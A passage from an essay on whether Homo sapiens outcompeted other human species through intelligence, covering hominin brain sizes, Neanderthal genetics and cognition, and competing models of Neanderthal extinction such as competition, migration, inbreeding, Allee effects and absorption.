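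Intelligence doesn't explain these differences. Domestic animals tend to have smaller brains than their wild relatives, and the Hawaiian crow is one of the few birds known to use tools skilfully. Cattle and dogs prosper because they are useful to people. Rats and house crows prosper because they can live on what people grow, store or throw away, and they breed fast enough to replace the ones people kill. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the island species at greatest risk were mostly those with small ranges and few types of habitat. Nearly 97% of island primate species were threatened, but only 70 of the 206 island species in the rat and mouse family were, which was fewer than expected.

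Flexibility helps an animal that lives on human leftovers. A crow that can learn to open a bin has an advantage over one that can't, but only where people leave food and tolerate crows. A large population also doesn't make a species free. By the measures of success used earlier, cattle score highly on numbers but very poorly on control. They far outnumber any wild mammal of their size, but people decide where they live, which of them breed and when they die.

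### What intelligence changes in the equations

The equations contain no term for intelligence. Intelligence can affect the outcome only by changing the other terms, and humans have used it to change nearly all of them. Farming raised the human carrying capacity from a few million people to billions. A higher carrying capacity alone can displace another species. In the second row of the table, where the two species coexist, species 2 dies out if K₁ rises above 160, even though each member of species 1 harms it no more than before.

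Intelligence also raises the competition coefficients. Most animals eat a limited range of foods in a limited range of places, so they compete with few other species. People have learned to use grassland, forest, rivers and the sea, and now compete to some extent with almost every large animal. Better weapons raise h, the share of a population that hunters kill, and h can rise faster than slow-breeding prey can evolve a defence.

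A species survives competition if its carrying capacity exceeds what its rival takes from it, however intelligent the rival is. A highly intelligent species that shared no resources with others would have a competition coefficient near zero and would displace nothing by competing, while a snake or a fungus can cause an extinction with little or no intelligence. Intelligence in the victim also helps only if it changes one of the terms, for example by letting animals learn to avoid hunters.

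Human intelligence also lets people notice that another species is disappearing and stop contributing to its decline, which no snake or fungus can do. Wolves and mountain gorillas have benefited from this, but their recovery will last only as long as people want it to.

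## Whether Homo sapiens was the cleverest human species

For most of its existence, *Homo sapiens* was one of several human species. The others needed much the same food and shelter, and all are now extinct. Their extinction is the closest thing biology has to a test of the second species argument, but only if *Homo sapiens* was the most intelligent human species.

### Seven kinds of hominin

The table gives approximate figures. The time spans run from the oldest known fossil to the youngest, so the true spans were probably longer.

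| Hominin | Lived (years ago) | Brain volume (cm³) | Known time span (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paranthropus* (three species) | 2.7 million to 1 million | 400–550 | 1.7 million |
| *Homo erectus* | 2 million to 110,000 | 550–1,250 | 1.9 million |
| *Homo naledi* | 335,000 to 240,000 | 465–610 | 95,000 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 to 50,000 | 430 | 50,000 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 | 1,350–1,500 on average | 360,000 |
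| Denisovans | 200,000 to 50,000 or later | 1,420 (one skull) | at least 150,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 to today | 1,350–1,500 on average | 300,000 so far |

The Denisovans were an Asian sister group of the Neanderthals, known mainly from DNA. Their brain volume is from a skull found in Harbin, China, which researchers identified as Denisovan in 2025. Most of the other volumes for the genus *Homo* come from *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

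Small-brained humans lived alongside larger-brained ones for a very long time, despite any advantage a large brain gave. Two species with brains less than half the size of a modern human's survived into the time of *Homo sapiens*. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa when early *Homo sapiens* was already on the continent. Some researchers think it deliberately disposed of its dead, though others dispute the evidence. *Homo floresiensis*, which stood about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. Its brain was no larger than a chimpanzee's, but it made stone tools.

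Neanderthals had brains as large as ours. Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018), in *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, estimated the brain volumes of four Neanderthals and four early members of *Homo sapiens*. The averages were about 1,310 cm³ for the Neanderthals, 1,290 for early *Homo sapiens* and 1,250 for living people, and the differences were not statistically significant. Human brains have probably shrunk since the Ice Age. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a peak average of 1,499 cm³ for *Homo sapiens*, in the late Palaeolithic.

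How long each species lasted depends on where researchers draw the line between species. If only the later, typical Neanderthals count, their record starts about 130,000 years ago and lasts about 90,000 years, much less than that of *Homo sapiens*. If the early forms count too, Neanderthals lasted longer than *Homo sapiens* has so far.

### Growth within species

Brains can get larger over millions of years because large-brained species replace small-brained ones, or because brain size increases within each species over generations. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish between these two processes using 285 skulls from the past 7 million years.

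The researchers split each skull's age into two numbers: the average age of its species' skulls, and how much older or younger the skull was than that average. If brain size increased because new species replaced old ones, the first number should predict brain size, since later species would have larger brains. If brain size increased within species, the second number should predict it. The researchers split body mass in the same way and corrected for how closely the species are related.

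Later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members, but later species did not have larger brains than earlier species of the same body mass. Brain size increased faster within more recent species, and fastest in Neanderthals.

The result held in 24 versions of the analysis, including several that sorted the skulls into species differently. It still depends heavily on estimates, because 184 of the skulls had no matching body mass. The team drew plausible values for these at random from the range for each skull's species and repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times. The method also can't distinguish a steady increase in brain size across a species from the replacement of its smaller-brained populations by larger-brained ones.

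Other researchers doubt that the growth was so steady. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that brain size stayed the same too often for processes within species to explain the trend. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found two periods of growth, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, each after a long period of little change. The second period of growth fits the fast growth that Püschel and colleagues found in recent species. The 800,000 years of little change before it are harder to reconcile with their result, because *Homo erectus* was alive throughout.

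If Püschel's team is right, the main reason human brains became large was not that cleverer species kept eliminating duller ones. Larger-brained species could still have had an advantage when they met smaller-brained ones, but the team did not test that.

### Competition between hominin species

Van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, looked for signs of competition in the dates at which 17 hominin species appeared and died out. When closely related species compete, new ones should appear more slowly as the available ways of life fill up, and existing ones should die out faster. The model has this form:

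rate = r₀ × e^(gD)

Here D is the number of hominin species alive at the time, r₀ is the rate when D is zero, and g is how strongly the rate depends on D. Competition should make g negative for the appearance of new species and positive for extinction.

Across all hominins, new species seem to have appeared more slowly when many species already existed (with a probability of 73 to 82% in the models). But within *Homo*, new species probably appeared faster when there were more hominin species (68 to 84%), and species probably died out more slowly (77 to nearly 100%). Both patterns are very rare in other animals.

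Van Holstein and Foley suggest that *Homo* species kept spreading into new regions, perhaps because competitors pushed them out of old ones, and that tools let them take up new ways of life there. To explain the extinctions, they propose that one innovative species sometimes replaced several others at about the same time. *Homo erectus* may have replaced earlier members of the genus in this way, and *Homo sapiens* may have replaced its last surviving relatives.

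The extinction result is weaker than it looks. Hominin species were most numerous about 2 million years ago, and several *Homo* species died out much later, when few hominin species were left. Anything that killed those species, including a change in climate, would produce the same correlation, and the models did not include climate. The probabilities above 99% come from models that allow for missing fossils by extending each species' time span. Those models date the Neanderthals' extinction to about 10,000 years ago, some 30,000 years after their last known fossils. With the published fossil dates, the probability falls to 77%.

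Only seven of the 17 species belonged to *Homo*, and they did not include *Homo naledi* or the Denisovans. The models also contained no measure of intelligence. At best, they can show that the number of species affected what happened to each one, but not which species won or why.

### What Neanderthal skulls reveal

Neanderthal skulls were longer and lower than ours, so their brains had a different shape. Researchers have often inferred from this that Neanderthals had different abilities. For example, in a study reported by National Geographic, researchers concluded that Neanderthals devoted more of their brains to vision and body control. The researchers suggested that this left less room for social thinking, which might explain why Neanderthals lived in smaller groups.

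Kochiyama and colleagues tried to estimate the size of individual brain regions in Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*. They averaged the brain scans of 1,185 living people, then deformed the average brain by computer to fit each fossil skull. Relative to the rest of the brain, Neanderthals had a smaller cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps control movement and contributes to language and memory. The ratio of cerebellum to cerebrum averaged 0.127 in Neanderthals and 0.135 in early *Homo sapiens*. The team proposed that this difference limited Neanderthals' ability to adapt and contributed to their replacement.

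The sample was very small, with four skulls in each group, and the groups overlapped. The highest of the eight ratios, calculated from the team's published volumes, was 0.140, for the Neanderthal Amud 1. The link with ability is also weak. Among living people, cerebellum size was most closely related to a test score for attention and inhibition, but the published statistics imply a correlation of only about 0.13, which means that cerebellum size accounts for less than 2% of the differences in that score.

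In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026) examined whether the differences between the brains of Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens* were unusually large, using the same kind of method to compare 100 Han Chinese people with 100 Americans of European ancestry. In nine of 13 brain regions, the two living groups differed more than Kochiyama's team had reported for Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*. Hardly anyone thinks the differences between the living groups have evolutionary significance, so Schoenemann and colleagues see no reason to treat the differences between Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens* otherwise.

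They also estimated that the brain differences would predict a gap in ability of at most 0.14 standard deviations, or about two IQ points. With a gap of 0.14, a randomly chosen *Homo sapiens* would outscore a randomly chosen member of the other species about 54% of the time.

Naomichi Ogihara, who worked on the 2018 study, replied that even a small average difference could matter over many generations (Cottier, 2026, *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*). Small differences in averages do have larger effects at the extremes. If the gap were 0.14 standard deviations and both species had the same spread, the share of *Homo sapiens* scoring more than three standard deviations above their own average would be about 1.6 times the share of Neanderthals above that same score. But a population twice as large would have twice as many such people even if average ability were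 the same.

### Tools, pigments and graves

Archaeologists have found much the same behaviour in Neanderthals as in the *Homo sapiens* of their time. Neanderthals shaped stone cores so that they could strike off flakes of a planned form. They heated birch bark to make glue for attaching stone tools to handles. At Neumark-Nord in Germany, about 125,000 years ago, they broke up the bones of more than 170 large animals and heated the fragments in water to extract the fat. Smithsonian magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals?* lists this "fat factory" among the signs of their intelligence.

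Evidence of symbolic behaviour is more disputed. Neanderthals used red and black pigments, but pigments can have practical uses, such as tanning hides. Mineral crusts over red markings in three Spanish caves appear to be about 65,000 years old, well before *Homo sapiens* is known to have reached the region. If that date is right, Neanderthals made the markings, but critics argue that water may have altered the crusts and made them look older than they are. Several Neanderthals, including one found at La Chapelle-aux-Saints in France, seem to have been buried deliberately. It is much less certain that anyone left offerings with them.

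*Homo sapiens* left things that Neanderthals apparently did not, such as carved figures of animals and bone flutes. But these appear only in about the last 45,000 years, when *Homo sapiens* had existed for over 200,000 years. If the absence of carvings showed that a species couldn't make them, then most of our own ancestors couldn't have made them either. Population size and accumulated knowledge could also explain the difference.

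*Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* describes how Chris Stringer, a leading expert on Neanderthals, came to think that the behavioural gap between them and *Homo sapiens* was much narrower than he once believed, though not closed. The paper also criticizes a common argument among researchers that *Homo sapiens* must have been superior because it survived. This argument can't help to explain the survival because it assumes the explanation.

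### Genes that affect the brain

DNA could reveal differences that skulls don't preserve. Geneticists have compared Neanderthal genomes with those of living people and listed the protein changes that nearly everyone today has but Neanderthals lacked. Some genes once thought to distinguish us from other human species turned out not to. For example, according to *From fossils to mind*, Neanderthals and Denisovans shared our changes in FOXP2, a gene important for speech.

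The best-known remaining candidate is TKTL1. At one position in its protein, Neanderthals had the amino acid lysine and almost all living people have arginine. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues tested both versions in animals, in human fetal brain tissue and in organoids, which are small clusters of brain cells grown from stem cells. The modern version produced more basal radial glia, a type of stem cell that makes neurons, and so more neurons. The team suggested that the change helped enlarge the frontal lobe in *Homo sapiens*.

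Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, found 62 people with the Neanderthal version among about 455,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Five unrelated carriers had brain scans, and their frontal lobes were mostly within the middle half of the range for similar people without the variant. Four of the nine male carriers in the education comparison had a degree. The gene is on the X chromosome, of which men normally have only one copy, so these men had no modern version to compensate.

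This is good evidence against a drastic effect, but nine men are too few to rule out a moderate one. The true share of such carriers with degrees could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The carriers also have an otherwise modern genome, which might compensate for a change that mattered more in Neanderthals.

The same researchers checked 37 other positions where all modern humans were supposed to differ from Neanderthals. At 17 of these positions, they found a total of 103 people with the older version. Nearly as many of them had African or East Asian ancestry as had European ancestry, although the great majority of the volunteers were European. Some changes had looked universal because geneticists had relied too heavily on European data.

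Experiments on two other genes have similar limits. In 2021 researchers gave organoids the Neanderthal version of NOVA1, a gene that regulates how neurons process many other genes' instructions. The organoids grew more slowly and had a rougher surface. Tomislav Maricic, Svante Pääbo and colleagues replied that the gene editing may have deleted part of one copy of NOVA1, which could have caused the changes by itself. In 2025 another team gave mice a modern human change in ADSL, which makes an enzyme involved in building DNA. Female mice with the change got to water more often than their littermates when it was scarce, but this falls far short of showing that the change affected human intelligence.

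### A Neanderthal variant in living people

Many people outside Africa carry some Neanderthal DNA because their ancestors interbred with Neanderthals around 47,000 years ago. In November 2026 Hugo Zeberg and Pääbo reported that one inherited variant, a deletion of four DNA letters near the gene DAAM1, affects the brain. Anthropology.net's *Four missing letters of Neanderthal DNA* (2026) describes how they traced the deletion to Neanderthals. All five Neanderthals with high-quality genomes had it, while people in sub-Saharan Africa lack it. The surrounding block of Neanderthal DNA is also too long to have survived intact from an ancestor shared by Neanderthals and modern humans.

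Each copy of the variant is associated with a 0.85 cm³ smaller occipital lobe, the brain's main visual area. That is about 0.6% of the lobe's average volume in Kochiyama's study. People with two copies also have nearly 10% lower odds of schizophrenia. Zeberg and Pääbo found no link with intelligence. They found a faint link with education, amounting to at most 13 fewer days of schooling per copy within the margin of error.

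Neanderthals had larger occipital lobes than *Homo sapiens*, even though this variant reduces their size. In National Geographic's *The Surprising Upside of Having a Little Neanderthal DNA* (2026), Pääbo explains that many genes affect the size of the lobe, and together they could have made it larger in Neanderthals. We can't infer from a single gene what a Neanderthal's brain was like, let alone how well it worked.

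The Neanderthal variants people carry today are also a biased sample, because natural selection would have removed any that seriously harmed the brain in people of mixed ancestry. Almost nobody alive has Neanderthal DNA in certain long stretches of the genome, called Neanderthal deserts. *Effects of introgressed Neanderthal alleles on present-day brain morphology* (2026) found that these deserts are especially rich in DNA that affects the brain. Selection may therefore have removed Neanderthal variants that changed the brain for the worse. But a variant can be harmful in a mixed genome just because it works badly with the other species' genes, so the deserts don't show that Neanderthals were less intelligent.

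### How large the difference could have been

The estimate of 0.14 standard deviations is the only figure anyone has put on the gap between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* from these brain reconstructions, and it is easy to read too much into it. A prediction of this kind is roughly the product of two numbers:

predicted gap in ability = r × d

Here d is the difference in the size of a brain region, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between that region's size and ability among living people. If r is 0.13, as for the cerebellum and attention, a region one standard deviation smaller would predict a gap in ability of 0.13 standard deviations. To predict a gap of half a standard deviation, the region would have to be nearly four standard deviations smaller. The method would therefore predict a small gap for almost any realistic difference in anatomy. It also can't detect differences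 in how neurons connect or work, which can't be seen in a cast of a skull.

We can't rule out that *Homo sapiens* was half a standard deviation better than Neanderthals at some particular ability, such as planning or language. With a gap that size, about 31% of Neanderthals would still have been better at it than the average *Homo sapiens*, and the two species could easily have left similar tools. We also can't rule out that Neanderthals were slightly better at some things. A gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees is very unlikely, because Neanderthals made glue and rendered fat, which no chimpanzee does.

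Much less is known about the other species. The Denisovans had large brains, but archaeologists can confidently link very few tools to them. *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* were probably less intelligent than *Homo sapiens*, given that their brains were much smaller and their body plans broadly similar, but there is no good way to estimate how much less.

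## Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for almost 400,000 years, then disappeared within several thousand years of the main arrival of *Homo sapiens*. The timing suggests that the newcomers contributed to the disappearance. But researchers have reproduced it in models that give *Homo sapiens* a cultural advantage, in models based on interbreeding, and in models with no advantage, so we can't infer the cause from the disappearance alone.

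### Failed arrivals and the last Neanderthals

*Homo sapiens* entered Eurasia several times before settling there permanently. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) cite genetic evidence that early members of our species interbred with Neanderthals 200,000 to 250,000 years ago. Others were living in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, by 120,000 years ago. Those lineages apparently died out. The expansion that produced everyone now living outside Africa came only 60,000 to 70,000 years ago.

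Some early groups of *Homo sapiens* also failed to last in Europe. A woman who lived at Zlatý kůň in Czechia about 45,000 years ago seems to have left no descendants among later peoples. The people of Bacho Kiro Cave in Bulgaria, 46,000 to 43,000 years ago, were more closely related to East Asians than to later Europeans. *Not by demography alone* (Currie and Meneganzin, 2022) infers that several waves of *Homo sapiens* reached Europe and met different fates. The groups that vanished belonged to the same species as those that lasted and presumably had much the same abilities, so something else must explain why only some survived.

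*Homo sapiens* had reached northwestern Europe by about 47,000 years ago, and Neanderthals were gone from most of the continent by 41,000 to 39,000 years ago, so the two overlapped for roughly 6,000 to 8,000 years. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* argues that Neanderthals survived even later in southern Iberia, until about 36,000 years ago, in a region that *Homo sapiens* had not yet settled. However, *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (2018) cites newer work that attributes such late Iberian dates to contamination and puts the youngest Neanderthal sites there at 41,000 to 42,000 years old.

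A 45,000-year-old bone retains only about 0.4% of its original radiocarbon, so even slight contamination can make it look much younger. If modern carbon makes up 1% of the sample, the bone will appear to be about 35,000 years old. Researchers have discounted several dates younger than 40,000 years from the Belgian cave of Goyet for this reason.

### Interbreeding

Modern humans and Neanderthals interbred about 47,000 years ago, which left Neanderthal DNA in people outside Africa. In 2004, *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion* concluded from simulations that the two populations had hardly interbred, probably because they could not produce healthy offspring. The first Neanderthal genome, published in 2010, showed that this conclusion was wrong.

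*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 13 sequenced *Homo sapiens* from Eurasia older than 40,000 years have Neanderthal ancestry. Four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. But none of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with usable nuclear DNA has a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor.

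The team looked for long unbroken stretches of *Homo sapiens* DNA, which break into shorter pieces with each generation. Interbreeding within the previous 500 generations should have left several stretches longer than one centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance, but the longest they found was 0.41 centimorgans.

Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest several explanations. If *Homo sapiens* picked up Neanderthal DNA early in its expansion, everyone descended from that mixed population would carry some, while *Homo sapiens* DNA would have entered only a few local Neanderthal groups. Children of mixed couples may also have grown up mostly among *Homo sapiens*, or fared worse in Neanderthal groups.

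### A narrow lineage with little sign of close inbreeding

Neanderthals were never numerous. Geneticists usually estimate their effective population size at a few thousand. This is the size of an idealized population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate. Estimates of the actual population range from 5,000 to 70,000. The parents of one Neanderthal woman from Denisova Cave in Siberia were about as closely related as half-siblings. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* interprets abnormal bones from a Spanish cave as signs of inbreeding. Many researchers concluded that inbreeding contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction.

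Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) examines mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Of 22 late Neanderthals, 20 belonged to a single maternal lineage that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago. Archaeological sites from the cold period around that time are concentrated in southern France. The team infers that a small population survived there and later spread across Europe, largely replacing the older lineages. The effective population size fell sharply from about 44,500 years ago and reached its minimum about 42,000 years ago.

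Bossoms Mesa and colleagues collected DNA from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France, most of them in Belgium's Meuse Basin. They found no close relatives among the individuals they could compare. One Neanderthal from Goyet yielded a high-quality genome, which lacked the long stretches of DNA, identical on both copies of a chromosome, that appear when close relatives have children together. Harmful mutations had not become significantly more common over time.

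The two results are compatible. A population can descend from a few ancestors and still be large enough, 20,000 years later, for people to avoid having children with their cousins. The Goyet genome does show low diversity overall, as expected after a long history of small numbers. Mitochondrial DNA can also exaggerate how much a population shrank, because it traces only the maternal line. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, from lineages that had separated about 118,000 years ago. They also found a very old maternal lineage in a tooth from Couvin in Belgium.

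The evidence against inbreeding is still limited, resting mainly on the Goyet genome and a similar one from Vindija Cave in Croatia. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues date the Goyet individual to about 45,000 years ago, just before the decline that Fotiadou and colleagues detected, though an earlier radiocarbon date of 43,000 to 42,000 years would put it in the middle of the decline. Inbreeding could have increased in the Neanderthals' last few centuries without showing up in either genome. The finding on mutations is stronger evidence against a steady genetic decay than against a constant handicap. Neanderthals may have carried more harmful mutations than *Homo sapiens* all along, but if so, they had survived with them for hundreds of thousands of years.

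### Competition with or without a cleverer rival

Most competition models start from the equations described earlier, in which each species reduces the resources available to the other. In the 1990s, the physicist Flores applied this approach in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction* and found that the Neanderthals' extinction seemed unavoidable. Such models assume that Neanderthals and modern humans needed the same things. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) supports this assumption with climate reconstructions and archaeological sites, which show that both used similar environments.

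*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) models competition in which each species' level of culture interacts with its population size. In the model, a small *Homo sapiens* population can drive out a larger Neanderthal one even if the two are equally intelligent, provided it starts with a high enough level of culture. A difference in learning ability can have the same effect. Exclusion is more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes, or when the gap in culture affects how much harm each species does to the other. As the group with more culture becomes more dominant, its cultural lead can also widen, which makes it more dominant still.

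The model assumes the initial cultural lead, and *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority* (2016) raises the question of why Neanderthals would not simply have copied the newcomers. The archaeology doesn't clearly show such a lead. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) reports that the tools the two populations made in the Levant before the replacement are indistinguishable. The full set of new tools and art reached Siberia, East Asia and Australia only 10,000 to 20,000 years after the replacement. The burst of new culture in Europe may therefore have resulted from the expansion, as people encountered new surroundings and new neighbours.

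The climate scientist Axel Timmermann compared several possible causes in a simulation that moves Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* across a map as the climate changes. *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020) reports that the abrupt warming and cooling of the last Ice Age did not drive the extinction as a whole, though it mattered in some regions, particularly northern Europe. Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* reports the conclusion that only competition can explain such a rapid disappearance. That is a strong claim to base on a simulation, because Timmermann could rule out climate and interbreeding only in the forms the model represents. A different model might reproduce the same timing without giving *Homo sapiens* any advantage.

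Food probably played some part. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying* found that coexistence depended on how many plant-eating animals the land could support. This is consistent with competition, but it doesn't require one species to have been the better hunter, because two equally good hunters will also crowd each other out when game is scarce.

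### Migration and chance

Kolodny and Feldman built a model in which neither species is better at anything. They divided Europe into territories, each occupied by one band of hunter-gatherers. At every step a random band dies out, and a copy of another random band takes its place. Occasionally a band arrives from Africa and may take the empty territory instead. The two species don't interbreed in the model.

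*Homo sapiens* always replaces the Neanderthals eventually, because more bands can arrive from Africa if its last band in Europe dies out, whereas the last Neanderthal band has no such reserve. Suppose Europe has 100 bands, each with its own territory. When a migrant band takes over one territory, there is a one in 100 chance that its descendants will eventually occupy all 100. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one had succeeded would be 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after about 460.

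Endless one-way migration guarantees that modern humans eventually replace Neanderthals, so the only test is whether they do so fast enough. Kolodny and Feldman assumed that the two species had coexisted for 12,000 years. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, their model fails only if a territory changed hands less than once every 500 years or so. Few people know how often Ice Age bands replaced one another, but once every 500 years isn't a demanding rate. If the species overlapped for only 6,000 years, territories would have to change hands about twice as often.

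The assumption of one-way migration is less secure. Archaeologists have found no evidence that Neanderthals moved into Africa, but that might be because *Homo sapiens* kept them out. Kolodny and Feldman therefore also modelled migration in both directions. If Africa held ten times as many bands and every band was equally likely to migrate, the odds in favour of *Homo sapiens* would be somewhat less than 100 to one, because the larger population sends out more migrants and each one enters a smaller population that is easier to take over.

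Chance can also outweigh a real advantage in small populations. Kolodny and Feldman estimate that a fitness difference of 0.1% to 1% might have had little effect where groups of a few hundred or a few thousand met. Neanderthals could have disappeared even if they were slightly better adapted to Europe.

### Small populations on their own

In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019), Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations without including *Homo sapiens*. They used software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals, and based the Neanderthals' birth and death rates mainly on those of living hunter-gatherers. They then tested three dangers to small populations: inbreeding, the Allee effect and bad luck. In the Allee effect, individuals reproduce less at low density because mates and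 helpers are hard to find. Bad luck matters because a small group can easily have several years with few births or too few girls.

Inbreeding alone threatened only populations that started with about 50 people, which fits the 2026 genomes. The Allee effect was much more dangerous. The team modelled it with the formula:

share of women giving birth each year = p₀ × N ÷ (N + A)

Here p₀ is the share who would give birth if population size did not limit breeding, N is the population size, and A is the strength of the Allee effect. The team set p₀ at 0.33, or one birth every three years. With 1,000 people and A at 301, the share falls to about 0.25, or one birth every four years. All ten populations simulated with these values died out within 10,000 years.

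Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals. The team argues that the result is realistic because many living hunter-gatherers have births four years apart, but those people have not died out, which is also a reason to doubt it. Some of them have intervals as long as 5.4 years, so the result must depend heavily on the death rates in the model.

The timing is also hard to explain with this model, because Neanderthals had already lived in small populations for hundreds of thousands of years. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a small population can survive for a long time until several kinds of bad luck coincide. That is possible, but if such a disaster was equally likely at any time in about 390,000 years, the chance that it fell within the roughly 7,000 years of overlap with *Homo sapiens* was about 2%. They also offer a better explanation, which is that bands of *Homo sapiens* settling between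 Neanderthal bands could have isolated the Neanderthals from one another without competing for food. This isolation would have made every danger of a small population worse.

Currie and Meneganzin describe another model, by Degioanni and colleagues, in which a fall of less than 4% in the fertility of young first-time mothers is enough to drive Neanderthals extinct over 10,000 years. Archaeologists would not be able to detect a change that small.

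### Absorption

Neanderthals might also have disappeared by merging with the newcomers, as Scotland's wildcats are merging with domestic cats. If newcomers replace a fraction m of a population's ancestry in each generation, the share of the original ancestry left after t generations is:

share left = (1 − m)^t

If immigrants contribute 1% of a population's gene pool each generation (m = 1%), a third of the original ancestry is gone after 40 generations and half after 69. After 400 generations, or about 10,000 years, less than 2% remains (0.99^400 ≈ 0.018), even if nobody dies early or loses a fight.

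Living people outside Africa have about 2% Neanderthal DNA, but it is a coincidence that this matches the calculated figure. The calculation gives the share that would remain in a population that had once been entirely Neanderthal, whereas most people alive today descend mainly from an African population that absorbed a little Neanderthal DNA. A different choice of m or t would also have given a quite different number.

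Amadei and colleagues use the same formula, with groups of *Homo sapiens* joining Neanderthal tribes every 50 to 150 years. If the newcomers make up 0.8% to 8% of the adults of reproductive age each time, then after 10,000 to 30,000 years, 99% of people have two *Homo sapiens* copies of any given gene. To reach that level within a 7,000-year overlap, with arrivals every 50 years, the newcomers would need to make up nearly 4% of those adults each time.

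The model's main weakness is its poor fit with the DNA of the last Neanderthals. At a mixing rate of 1% per generation, their DNA should have shown clear signs of mixing within 1,000 years, but none of the 16 with usable DNA shows them. Amadei and colleagues admit that some genetic data seem to conflict with their model, but suggest that the late Neanderthals we can still recognize came from rare, isolated groups that had not mixed.

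None of the 16 late Neanderthals sampled shows recent mixing with *Homo sapiens*. If only a fifth of late Neanderthals had recent *Homo sapiens* ancestors, a random sample of 16 would miss them about 3% of the time. But the sample isn't random. Many of the 16 come from Belgium and nearby parts of France, and radiocarbon dates on bone tools suggest that the two populations may never have overlapped in Belgium. The remains of one of the 16, from Arcy-sur-Cure in France, did come from a layer that also contained a *Homo sapiens* bone, yet that individual shows no recent mixing either.

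It is more plausible that *Homo sapiens* absorbed the Neanderthals than the reverse. If children of mixed couples mostly joined *Homo sapiens* groups, Neanderthal groups would have lost those children and stayed genetically unmixed as they shrank. Interbreeding can also accompany competition. *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* describes simulations in which *Homo sapiens* outcompetes the Neanderthals while acquiring some of their genes.

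### Social networks and recent simulations

In a 2026 study, Burke and colleagues adapted models from conservation biology to Europe between 60,000 and 35,000 years ago. According to Ancient Origins' *Study Rules Out Climate and Competition as Sole Causes of Neanderthal Extinction*, they concluded that neither climate nor direct competition fully explains the Neanderthals' disappearance, and that social networks and connections between regions mattered far more. A band with ties to a neighboring group can join it after a bad winter and find partners there for its children.

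Habitat loss alone seems insufficient to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* found that their population shrank while the area suitable for them stayed the same or grew, and suggests that scattered groups could no longer reach suitable land. But the Belgian and French genomes indicate that late Neanderthals in the northwest were fairly well connected. To show that networks decided the outcome, researchers would need evidence that *Homo sapiens* was better connected than Neanderthals at the same time and in the same places, before its numbers had grown. A larger population has more neighbours to connect with, so its good networks could be a result of its success.

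Anthropology.net's *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* describes another set of simulations, which appeared in November 2026 and covered Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago. The researchers sorted the 15,520 runs with a classification tree, which groups runs into branches by the settings that best separate their outcomes. In one branch of 12,982 runs, the Neanderthals died out before the end of the simulation 98.2% of the time. Climate rarely drove them extinct unless the *Homo sapiens* population grew large.

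A figure such as 98.2% depends on which settings the researchers tried and how often they tried each one, so it is not the probability that the Neanderthals would die out. The simulations also end some 13,000 years after Neanderthals had disappeared from most of Europe, so a run can count as an extinction even if they die out far later than they really did. The finding that extinction depended on the number of *Homo sapiens* is more informative, because it counts against explanations that rely on climate alone.

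### Whether demography is a separate cause

Several of these models explain the extinction by demography, meaning the size, structure and movement of populations. Kolodny and Feldman, as well as Vaesen and colleagues, treat demography as the default explanation, so researchers should turn to competition or climate only if they can rule it out. Currie and Meneganzin, both philosophers of science, argue that treating it as the default is a mistake because demography can't act by itself.

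The Neanderthals' disappearance has been compared to the Black Death. The plague spread quickly because Europeans lived close together, and they lived close together because they had built towns. It makes no sense to ask whether crowding or towns was the real cause. Similarly, a fall in fertility must have a cause of its own, such as hunger brought on by a bad climate or by competitors. Neanderthal groups were small either because of their surroundings or because of how they lived. Even Kolodny and Feldman's model depends on Africa having supported more people than Europe, which is a fact about the environment.

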